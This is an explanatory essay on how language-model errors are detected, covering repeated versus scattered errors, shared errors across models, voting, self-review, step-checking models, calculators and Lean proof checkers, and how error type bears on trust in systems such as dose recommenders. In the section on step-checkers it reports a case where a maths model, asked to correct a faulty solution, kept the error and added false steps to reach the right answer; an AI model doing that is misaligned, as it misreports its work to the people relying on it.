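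Another side experiment, also with 48 questions, suggests one source of false agreement. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most frequent answers fell from 50 to 29 per cent, and the larger model's from 46 to 39 per cent. With so few questions, the size of these falls is uncertain, but both models chose option D unusually rarely, whatever it contained. If a model guesses and tends to pick C, it will repeat its error without any false belief behind it. The error would look like a misconception if the options stayed in the same order, but shuffling them would show that the model was guessing.

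Agreement is more useful for saving money. In a simulation on the same data, Ding stopped sampling as soon as the answers clearly agreed. Stopping early used 60 per cent fewer samples on average and left the error rate unchanged.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues studied the errors that agreement between samples can't reveal. For each question, they took the answer a model gave at temperature 0 and drew 15 more with some randomness. When the first answer was wrong, they counted the error as repeated if all 15 others meant the same thing, and as scattered if any differed. This test is strict. An error with a 95 per cent chance of recurring in each new sample would recur in all 15 only 46 per cent of the time, so some of the errors they counted as scattered appeared in almost every sample.

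In a test of nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer scattered errors than the smaller ones on questions about science and general knowledge. They made about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. This may be partly because larger models hold firm false beliefs on some questions where smaller models only guess. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, since they make right answers look like repeated errors.

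Tan and colleagues then compared several detectors for the two kinds of error. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
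| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result in the first row follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy. If all the samples mean the same thing, the entropy is at its minimum, so the detector must score the error as at least as safe as any right answer. The next two rows are more informative, because neither detector compares samples, yet both did worse on repeated errors. A model tends to give these errors a high probability and to label them correct when asked.

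The classifiers did better, but they need training on answers that someone has already marked. For the last row, a second model processed the first model's answer, and the classifier used the internal activity of both. On Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors in science, a classifier using only Qwen's activity scored 0.83. Adding activity from Llama-3.2-3B, a model less than half the size, raised the score to 0.85, and adding Llama-3.1-70B's instead raised it to 0.88. The large model's activity alone gave 0.87, so much of its benefit may come from the model's greater knowledge. The small model's activity alone gave a slightly lower score than Qwen's but still improved the combination, which suggests that the two models miss different errors.

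### Whether different models share errors

Tan and colleagues tried a second model because they had found little overlap between models' repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. A second model therefore looks like an excellent safeguard against repeated errors.

Other studies find much more overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time in the first collection and 60 per cent in the second, compared with 13 and 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even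 when they came from different companies.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found even more agreement in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. They put 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They report that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. They conclude that the errors are shared misconceptions rather than random noise.

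These figures could all be right, because they measure different things. Suppose one model makes repeated errors on 100 questions. A second model gets 60 of them right and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 24 of the other 40. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models get wrong, so their measure would be 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. The overlap is 24 per cent of all the first model's errors. If the second model gives the shared answer in every sample on only ten of the 24 questions, the measure used by Tan and colleagues is 10 out of 100, or 10 per cent.

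It is also unclear whether the 87 per cent is the share of models that chose the most popular wrong option or the share of pairs of models that agreed. If ten models fail a question, and eight of them choose the same wrong option while the other two differ from the eight and from each other, then 80 per cent chose the most popular wrong option, but only 28 of the 45 pairs (62 per cent) agree.

The format of the questions also makes a large difference. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, and one is often more tempting than the others. The models tested by Tan and colleagues answered in their own words, which allows many more wrong answers. Format matters even among samples from one model. In Althoubi's results, two wrong samples gave the same answer with a probability of 0.61 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond, but only 0.10 to 0.26 on AIME.

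In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to correct for tempting options. For each pair of models, they used the wrong answers of 36 other models to estimate the expected agreement on each question, then measured how far the pair's agreement exceeded it. Their starting measure also differed from the others because it included every comparison in which at least one model was wrong.

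The correction is useful for finding models that are unusually alike, but less suited to judging whether a second opinion is safe. If every model chooses the same tempting wrong option, any two of them may look no more alike than expected, yet neither would catch the other's error. Someone adding a second model mainly needs to know how often it repeats the first model's errors, whatever the reason.

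The choice of models also matters. The 9.6 per cent comes from one pair of models that differ in size and come from different companies, and the larger model could presumably answer many of the questions the smaller one got wrong. Kim and colleagues averaged over all the pairs in their collections, including closely related ones. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

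Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from 2025 and 2026. On the 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on ten of the 14 questions they both missed, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on six of 12. The models would have agreed by chance on roughly a third of these questions. Models from different companies do seem to share some errors, but a few of the questions may have had incorrect answer keys, and the sample is too small to show how common shared errors are.

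### Votes among several models

On the Colombian law benchmark, shared errors made a majority vote of the 15 models less accurate than the best single model. The vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, and that the models collectively produce the correct answers but no unsupervised rule can recover them.

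Both parts of that conclusion are overstated. The models' individual scores ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent, with an average of about 75 per cent. The vote beat that average by almost ten points and did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. The 98.4 per cent figure is poor evidence of collective knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random and independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

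Manrique and colleagues are right that shared errors weakened the vote. If models with these scores had failed independently, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. But some of the shared failures came from flaws in the benchmark. A few of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received, and one had a self-contradictory answer option.

The gap between strong and weak models also affects how well voting works. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote was two points less accurate than the group's best model on an easier set of questions and ten points less accurate on a harder set. Two weak models can outvote a strong one even when their errors have little in common with those of other models.

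Mixing models worked better when they were similarly accurate. Chen took six such models and compared votes among three answers from different models with votes among three samples from the best one. The mixed votes were 2.7 points more accurate on average, and were more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was two points and could have been due to chance.

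Researchers often judge a group of models by how strongly each pair's errors correlate. Chen points out that these correlations don't determine how often the whole group fails. Suppose three models answer four two-option questions, and each gets two wrong.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gets wrong | Questions 1 and 2 | Questions 1 and 2 |
| Model 2 gets wrong | Questions 1 and 3 | Questions 1 and 3 |
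| Model 3 gets wrong | Questions 2 and 3 | Questions 1 and 4 |
| At least one model right | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Majority right | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In both groups, every pair of models shares exactly one error, so the pairwise correlations are identical. In the first group, at least one model answers each question correctly, but two models are wrong on each of three questions, a different pair each time. In the second group, every model is wrong on question 1, and the vote is right on every other question. The share of questions that at least one model answers correctly is only an upper limit on the accuracy of voting.

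Chen tested 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice as many as a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations between models predicted. But marking errors may explain part of this. Chen's best model scored only 83.6 per cent, even though the pool included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Four much smaller open models scored about 95 per cent in Althoubi's tests on MATH-500. If a marking program rejects a right answer because of the way models write it, it may reject that answer from all 67 models.

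Chen also tested the effect of format on 79 GPQA Diamond questions. When the models saw the four options, they never all failed the same question. Without the options, they all failed ten questions, or 12.7 per cent. Removing the options makes lucky guesses less likely, so all the models in a group fail together more often. It also allows a wider range of wrong answers, so two models that fail are less likely to give the same one. A free-response test can therefore make models look less alike by the measure of Kim and colleagues and more alike by Chen's.

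Adding voters brings diminishing returns when their errors correlate. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) treats N votes with an average error correlation of ρ as equivalent to

N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as about 2.6, and even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. The paper tried to lower the correlation on competition mathematics by telling samples from one model to use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. This did not help.

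The formula describes how much the result of a vote varies, not how accurate a very large vote will be. *Odds Law* shows that correlated voters can still reach the right answer almost every time if each remains more likely than not to be right in every kind of case. The remaining errors occur on questions that mislead most of the voters.

A panel can also use a voting threshold other than a simple majority. If a panel of ten models approves payments, for example, its owner could require eight approvals instead of six. That would block more legitimate payments, but a bad payment would pass only if at least eight models wrongly approved it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 language models on four tasks to study how to set such a threshold. It found that the best threshold depends on both how harmful each kind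 of mistake is and how often the models err together, so a threshold chosen by assuming that errors are independent can be wrong.

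## Verification: which errors each kind of check catches

Voting only counts answers, so it can't remove an error that most of the samples share. Verification means examining the answer or the working itself. The checker can be the model that gave the answer, or a separate verifier such as another model, a calculator or a program that checks proofs.

In one word problem, a shop takes 20 per cent off the price of a coat. A customer then uses a voucher for another $12 off and pays $84. What was the original price? Without the voucher, the customer would have paid $84 + $12 = $96. That is 80 per cent of the original price, so the original price was $96 ÷ 0.8 = $120.

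Suppose one model sets this problem up correctly but makes a slip, writing 84 + 12 = 98, and so answers 98 ÷ 0.8 = $122.50. Another model treats the voucher as coming off before the discount, so it works out 84 ÷ 0.8 = 105, adds 12 and answers $117. Its arithmetic is correct, but it has set the problem up wrongly. Like Billy's "fifty-six minutes forty", this error may have begun as a slip in reading.

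### Asking a model to check its own work

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists several checks that a model can make on an answer to a word problem. Four of them give these results for the coat:

| Check | $122.50 | $117, if the reviewer reads the question correctly | $117, if the reviewer repeats the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the calculation and compare | Finds that 84 + 12 is 96 | Gets $120 and finds the error | Gets $117 again |
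| Check the unit and the size | Finds nothing wrong | Finds nothing wrong | Finds nothing wrong |
| Confirm that every condition was used | Finds nothing wrong | Finds the error only by checking the order too | Finds nothing wrong |
| Put the answer back into the story | Ends at $86, not $84 | Ends at $81.60, not $84 | Ends at $84, as it should |

The last check can seem to confirm the wrong answer, even though it looks the most independent because it runs the story forwards instead of backwards. A reviewer who still thinks the voucher comes first will take $12 from $117, take 20 per cent from $105, and arrive at exactly $84.

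When a model checks its own answer, the same network processes the same words, so whatever made it put the voucher first will probably do so again. The text now also includes its earlier working, which suggests an interpretation that fits all the numbers. Solving the problem afresh, with the first answer hidden, would remove the influence of the earlier working but not the original cause of the misreading.

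Early studies of self-review were discouraging. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models were better at correcting errors than at locating them, which limits self-review because a model has to find an error before it can correct it.

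Stav and colleagues tested newer models and found that the results depend heavily on the task. In their logic puzzles, a model has to mark each statement in a set as true or false so that a long list of conditions holds. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. The other questions in the table are multiple-choice and come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Each figure is a percentage of all the questions.

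| | Logic puzzles: right before and after review | Right answers made wrong | Expert questions: right before and after review | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 2.1 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0.0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 0.4 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 0.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 8.5 |
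| Gemini 3 Pro (puzzles), 2.5 Pro (questions) | 97.0 → 100 | 0.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 9.3 |

On the logic puzzles, self-review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and made very few right answers wrong. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more than three-quarters of its right answers during review, although it gained slightly more new ones than it lost. With scores this low, many of the right answers may have been guesses, and the review may have replaced one guess with another.

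The puzzles spell out every condition, so a model has little to misread. Its errors are mostly failures to find a combination that works, and it can test any combination against the listed conditions. But with the coat, the model has to work out the conditions from the story, and a misreading changes the test as well as the answer. The results fit the idea that self-review removes errors of execution better than errors of understanding, but they don't prove it, because Stav and colleagues did not sort the errors by kind. They also did not compare self-review with giving a model a second attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

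A model sometimes fails to correct an error in its own answer that it would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same wrong statement, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 20 per cent of the same errors in its own reply has a "blind spot" of 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. The 14 open models that were not trained to reason had an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4 per cent.

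Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, so the models could have corrected most of these errors without help. Tsui attributes the blind spot to their training. The typical example in ordinary training data contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while a typical one written by a reasoning model contains dozens. Training on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent.

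Errors that a model corrects for a user but not for itself resemble slips by the test of knowledge. However, these models hadn't made the errors themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The rest could be conceptual errors, or slips that a model repeats regardless of whose work it is. The blind spot therefore accounts for only a small part of what models fail to correct in their own work. It also isn't total, since *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models not trained to reason can recover from errors inserted into their working.

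Two studies that compare types of error suggest opposite conclusions. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) argues that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, in set-up and logic, which they have more trouble correcting themselves. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of three older models, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168. A larger share of DeepSeek's errors were in set-up or logic. But Li does not report how often the models corrected each type, and with only 30 DeepSeek errors, the difference in correction rates could easily be chance. The models also labelled their own errors, and apparently did not label all of them. Li gives DeepSeek's shares as 44, 33 and 22 per cent. No whole number of errors out of 30 rounds to 44 per cent, but nine errors split four, three and two would give all three figures.

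*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that calculation errors were the hardest type to identify and correct, with an average score of 26.3 per cent. This is probably because a model that can't multiply reliably can't check a product reliably either. The common assumption that slips are easier to catch than misunderstandings may therefore be wrong when the checker has the same weakness as the solver.

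### Models that check each step

Developers can instead train a separate model to check the work. The simplest kind of checker judges only whether the final answer is right. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this takes little effort when answers are easy to check, but it doesn't identify the step that caused a failure. A process reward model scores every step. For example, if it gave "84 + 12 = 98" a score of 0.1 and the threshold for acceptance was 0.5, it would flag that step. Other checkers write their verdicts in words. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one version that marks each step correct or incorrect, and another that writes a reason before each mark.

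Checkers need examples of good and bad steps to learn from. For PRM800K, a well-known collection, people labelled the steps of models' solutions by hand. A cheaper method is to deliberately put errors into correct steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses 20,000 such examples. In some, the new step is false, for instance because it confuses "and" with "or". In others, the conclusion may be true, but the argument for it is circular or relies on something not yet established.

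Developers can also avoid hand labelling by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that process reward models trained this way measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. For example, few solutions that begin with 84 ÷ 0.8 = 105 will end at $120, so the step would get a low score even though its arithmetic is right. But "84 + 12 = 98" might get a high score if models usually corrected the mistake later.

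One solution to the coat problem contains the line 84 + 12 = 98, which a checker can reject without reading the question. In the $117 solution, the arithmetic is all correct, so the checker has to compare the working with the story and notice that the voucher comes second.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found such a difference. They asked six models, mostly from 2024, to find the first wrong step in 1,002 wrong solutions to school problems and 2,077 to harder problems. When the error was a misunderstanding of the question, the models tended to place it much later than it occurred. They showed no such tendency with calculation errors. A plausible explanation is that the models accepted the misreading and followed it until something in the working looked odd. In the coat problem, such a checker might accept 84 ÷ 0.8 and object only to adding the 12.

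Overall, GPT-4o found the first wrong step in 54 per cent of the school solutions and 39 per cent of the harder ones, compared with 18 and 10 per cent for picking a step at random. Giving it the correct solution raised its scores to only 64 and 44 per cent. The correct solution often follows a different route from the faulty one, so the models did better on the harder problems when they first rewrote it to follow the same route.

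Srivatsa and colleagues also found that a model's ability to solve a problem hardly predicted whether it would find the error in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model built to solve mathematics problems, was the worst at finding errors. In one case it solved a step correctly by itself, but when asked to correct a solution that got the step wrong, it left the error in place and added false steps afterwards to reach the correct answer.

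Most early tests of step-checkers used fairly easy problems. ProcessBench tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step in a solution, and PRMBench uses errors that a model has inserted. For a later test, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They failed any step that was wrong, insufficiently justified or based on an earlier mistake.

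Scores fell sharply. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7. The scoring method combines the share of correct work that a checker accepts with the share of faulty work that it catches:

score = 2 × (correct work accepted) × (errors caught) / (correct work accepted + errors caught)

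A checker that approves everything scores zero, however much of the work is correct. Weak checkers came close to approving everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 18.4 when it marked individual steps. Its results imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of correct steps and caught only about 10 per cent of wrong ones.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) places such leniency at one end of a scale and the rejection of good steps at the other. A checker can also notice that a solution is wrong but blame the wrong step. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro located errors better when they had to mark every step than when they had to name the first wrong one. GPT-5 scored 75.7 instead of 69.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8 instead of 52.5.

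Pandit and colleagues give examples of gaps in reasoning that are more serious than slips, though they do not divide their results by type of error. In one example, Gemini proved that an equality holds at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. A checker from ByteDance accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

gpt-oss-20B's score for checking individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9 when it reasoned for longer. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick judgements barely changed the score, as would be expected if the model missed the same errors each time.

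Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, which Pandit and colleagues connect with the earlier findings on self-review. But GPT-5 also caught fewer errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's, including its own, so Gemini's errors may simply have been harder to spot.

*MedPRMBench* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown by type of error. It contains 6,500 clinical questions, with 14 types of error deliberately introduced into the reasoning. The best general model scored 75.4 on the benchmark's scale. A small model trained on the benchmark's examples scored 86.6, but it was weakest on two kinds of omission, missed prerequisites and missed safety checks. Physicians reviewed the labels, but errors introduced on purpose may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

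Omissions are hard for a step-checker to catch because there is no wrong step to find. A wrong dose appears in the text, but catching a missing question about allergies requires knowing that it should have been asked. Omissions were also the largest category of error in the 35 datasets that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues examined, so this weakness could matter well beyond medicine.

### Calculators and programs

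A calculator makes the $122.50 error almost impossible. If the model enters 84 + 12, it gets 96, and the rest of its plan leads to $120. But if the other model enters 84 ÷ 0.8 + 12, it gets 117. The calculator receives only the expression, not the story, so it can't detect that the steps are in the wrong order.

Even slips don't disappear completely, because a model can still type 48 for 84 or copy the result wrongly. Correct values also don't guarantee a correct answer, as Abdollahi and colleagues found when they replaced models' miscalculated values with the right ones.

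When a model writes a whole program, the computer does more of the work, but the model still has to decide what to compute. In *LocationReasoner*, Koda, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs that choose sites for businesses in Boston. A simple request might be for an area with at least three car parks, while a hard one combines several conditions, such as a minimum number of businesses, strong restaurant spending, and a limit on the number of existing restaurants.

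| OpenAI o4-mini | Program ran | Program chose exactly the right areas | Wrong results among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 92% | 82% | 11% |
| Medium requests | 90% | 74% | 17% |
| Hard requests | 88% | 54% | 39% |

Harder requests hardly changed how often the program ran, but they made its results much less reliable. A crash at least shows the user that something is wrong, whereas a program that applies the wrong condition still returns a tidy list of areas. Koda and colleagues compared each list with their own reading of the request, so some of the mismatches may not be model errors. For example, one request rules out areas where the number of restaurants "dominates the area by 30%", which people could interpret in different ways.

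The right remedy depends on what the model lacks, as *EngTrace* (2025) illustrates with engineering problems. Three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models. Most errors by GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5 were in calculation. Calculation errors were also the largest group for gpt-oss-20b, but it made the most conceptual errors of the four, such as using a wrong formula. When the models received the equations they needed, only gpt-oss-20b improved. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B gained the most from extra reasoning. With so few models, the pattern is only suggestive, but it resembles the Tower of Hanoi results, where supplying the method did not help models that probably knew it already.

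A program can also compare a final answer with an answer key. This catches both $122.50 and $117, whatever caused them, but someone must already know the answer is $120. Keys are available for tests and training, but seldom for the questions people need answered.

Programs that compare answers with a key make mistakes too, mostly by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one of them rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers on the MATH-500 test and accepted no wrong ones. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were right, and most of these differed from the key only in language, format or notation.

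### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs. A program checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unlike a model that checks steps, it doesn't become less reliable on long arguments or accept a claim because it sounds reasonable.

To use Lean on the coat problem, someone first has to turn the story into a formal statement. With x as the original price, the correct statement is that if 0.8x − 12 = 84, then x = 120. Lean would reject a proof that x is 122.50, because the step 84 + 12 = 98 is false. But suppose the model that misread the question writes the statement itself, and writes that if 0.8(x − 12) = 84, then x = 117. This statement is true, so Lean will accept a proof of it. Lean can establish that 117 follows from the equation, but not that the equation matches the story. Lean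 would have rejected 117 if somebody else had written the correct equation.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the number type ℕ. But in Lean ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

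Trying to prove the theorem would expose that mistake, since a false statement has no valid proof. The more dangerous misstatements are true, like the one about the $117 coat, or so weak that they are easy to prove. An expert can usually tell whether a short statement says what was intended by reading it, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. At the time of the post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library.

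The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning works if a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. A successful proof gives less protection against a definition that makes the theorem too easy.

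Sometimes a formal proof covers only part of the argument. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Jason Rute quotes a report whose proof had a combinatorial part and a geometric part. Lean lacked many of the geometric ideas the proof needed, including a definition of the moduli space of curves, so the report separated out the combinatorial part, which did not depend on them. Checking that part in Lean does not catch errors in the geometry.

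OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows why it matters which errors a check catches. The company posted 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after the release.

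About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Xena reports that none of the three withdrawn ones did. A complete formalisation would very likely have caught the wrong sign, because Lean would normally reject a proof containing one. That is a better argument for Lean than the withdrawals, which all came from a single error. Even if the code made no difference, that error would have had a 55 per cent chance of landing in a manuscript without any.

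A paper can come with Lean code that leaves its main theorem unchecked. Of the roughly 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. A sign error elsewhere in that manuscript could go undetected, as it did in the withdrawn manuscripts. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

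Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the writer of the post ran out of memory trying to check it. The writer would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which could complete the check. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept an invalid proof. For many of OpenAI's manuscripts, nobody had yet run all the checks that Xena recommends, although Xena had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

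Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the original question, but a language model can help by comparing the two. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs its AI graders to reject a proof of something different from what was asked. But the model can also misread the question, so it is safer to have it write its own version of the statement before it sees the one under review.

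### Checks and errors compared

Few experiments have tested the same check on both slips and conceptual errors. In the table, "measured" marks entries supported by an experiment, and "argued" marks entries inferred from how the check works.

| Check | Arithmetic slip, such as $122.50 | Wrong set-up, such as $117 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Often misses even simple errors inserted into the model's own reply (measured, mostly on models not trained to reason) | Likely to repeat the misreading (argued) |
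| Step-checking model | Finds some, with no tendency to place them too late (measured, mostly on 2024 models) | Tends to place the error too late (measured, mostly on 2024 models) |
| Calculator or code | Prevents wrong arithmetic but not wrong inputs (argued); correct values rescued just over half of the failed attempts in one experiment (measured) | Computes the wrong set-up faithfully (argued) |
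| Comparison with an answer key | Catches it if the key is right (argued) | Catches it if the key is right (argued) |
| Proof checker | Rejects it wherever the formal proof covers the step (argued) | Catches it only if the formal statement is correct (argued) |

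## Whether the kind of error should change how far a system is trusted

Two systems with the same error rate can leave very different numbers of mistakes uncorrected, because most checks catch slips and conceptual errors at different rates. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems that recommend drug doses, and each gets the dose wrong for 200 of 10,000 patients, or 2 per cent. The first applies the right rules but occasionally misplaces a decimal point. The second never slips, but it doesn't account for kidney disease, which calls for a lower dose of some drugs, so all its errors are among the 2 per cent of patients who have the disease. There are good arguments for preferring either system, and for treating them as equal.

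### Three views of trust

The main argument for the slipping system is that understanding carries over to new cases. If a new drug leaves the body through the kidneys, a system that understands why kidney disease matters should lower the dose for patients who have it, even if nobody has tested the system on that drug. The slipping system's errors are also easier to catch. A pharmacist will query a dose of 50 mg where patients usually get 5 mg, but the doses from a system that overlooks kidney disease look normal.

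Doctors have made a similar argument about Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah. The company says its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time (Fortune, 2026). John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that accuracy claims "do not replace clinical judgment", because physicians understand each patient's circumstances.

Whyte also argued that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. That argument fits a different view, on which only the frequency and severity of errors matter. A patient who receives ten times the right dose is no better off because the system knew the right one. Signs of understanding are useful only if they help predict future errors, and counting the errors is simpler. It also avoids the need to classify them, which even experts often disagree about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence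 Policy, which supervises Doctronic, emphasizes harm. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to test an AI system the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to undo.

The argument for the kidney-blind system is that its errors are predictable. Once the hospital knows about the gap, it can send every kidney patient to a doctor, and the system will make no errors with anyone else. The slipping system could make an error with any patient, so the hospital can't pick out a group to send to a doctor.

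### What the checks leave behind

Suppose, for illustration, that a pharmacist checks every dose and catches 90 per cent of slips but only 30 per cent of conceptual errors. The system that makes slips would leave 0.2 per cent of patients with a wrong dose, and the system that ignores kidney function would leave 1.4 per cent.

| Errors per 10,000 patients | Slipping system | Kidney-blind system |
|---|---|---|
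| Before the check | 200 | 200 |
| After a check that catches 90% of slips and 30% of conceptual errors | 20 | 140 |
| After a check that catches 88% and 70% | 24 | 60 |

With the invented rates, the slipping system could make five times as many errors as the kidney-blind system and still have fewer left after the check (100 compared with 140).

The last row uses measured rates from *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, in which four AI models caught 88 per cent of numerical errors and 70 per cent of errors of interpretation. Numerical errors are more likely to be slips, and errors of interpretation are more likely to be conceptual. The gap between the two systems is much smaller with these rates, but it doesn't disappear.

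Someone who cares only about how often errors happen and how much harm they do can accept all of this by counting the errors that remain after the check. They might then prefer the system that ignores kidney function. If a misplaced decimal point did ten times as much harm as an unadjusted dose, the 20 remaining slips would do more harm than the 140 remaining conceptual errors.

Sending kidney patients to a doctor also changes the result, depending on how many of them the staff recognise. If they recognise 80 per cent, 40 kidney patients still go through the system, and the pharmacist misses the error in 28 of those cases. Staff would have to recognise about 86 per cent to match the 20 errors left by the system that makes slips.

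The arithmetic so far assumes that nobody learns from the errors they catch. But the kidney-blind system makes the same error with every kidney patient, and the pharmacist has a 30 per cent chance of catching it each time. On average, the pharmacist will miss two or three of these errors before catching one. If the hospital then works out the cause and sends the remaining kidney patients to a doctor, only those two or three errors get through. The slipping system still lets 20 errors through, because catching one slip doesn't help prevent the next.

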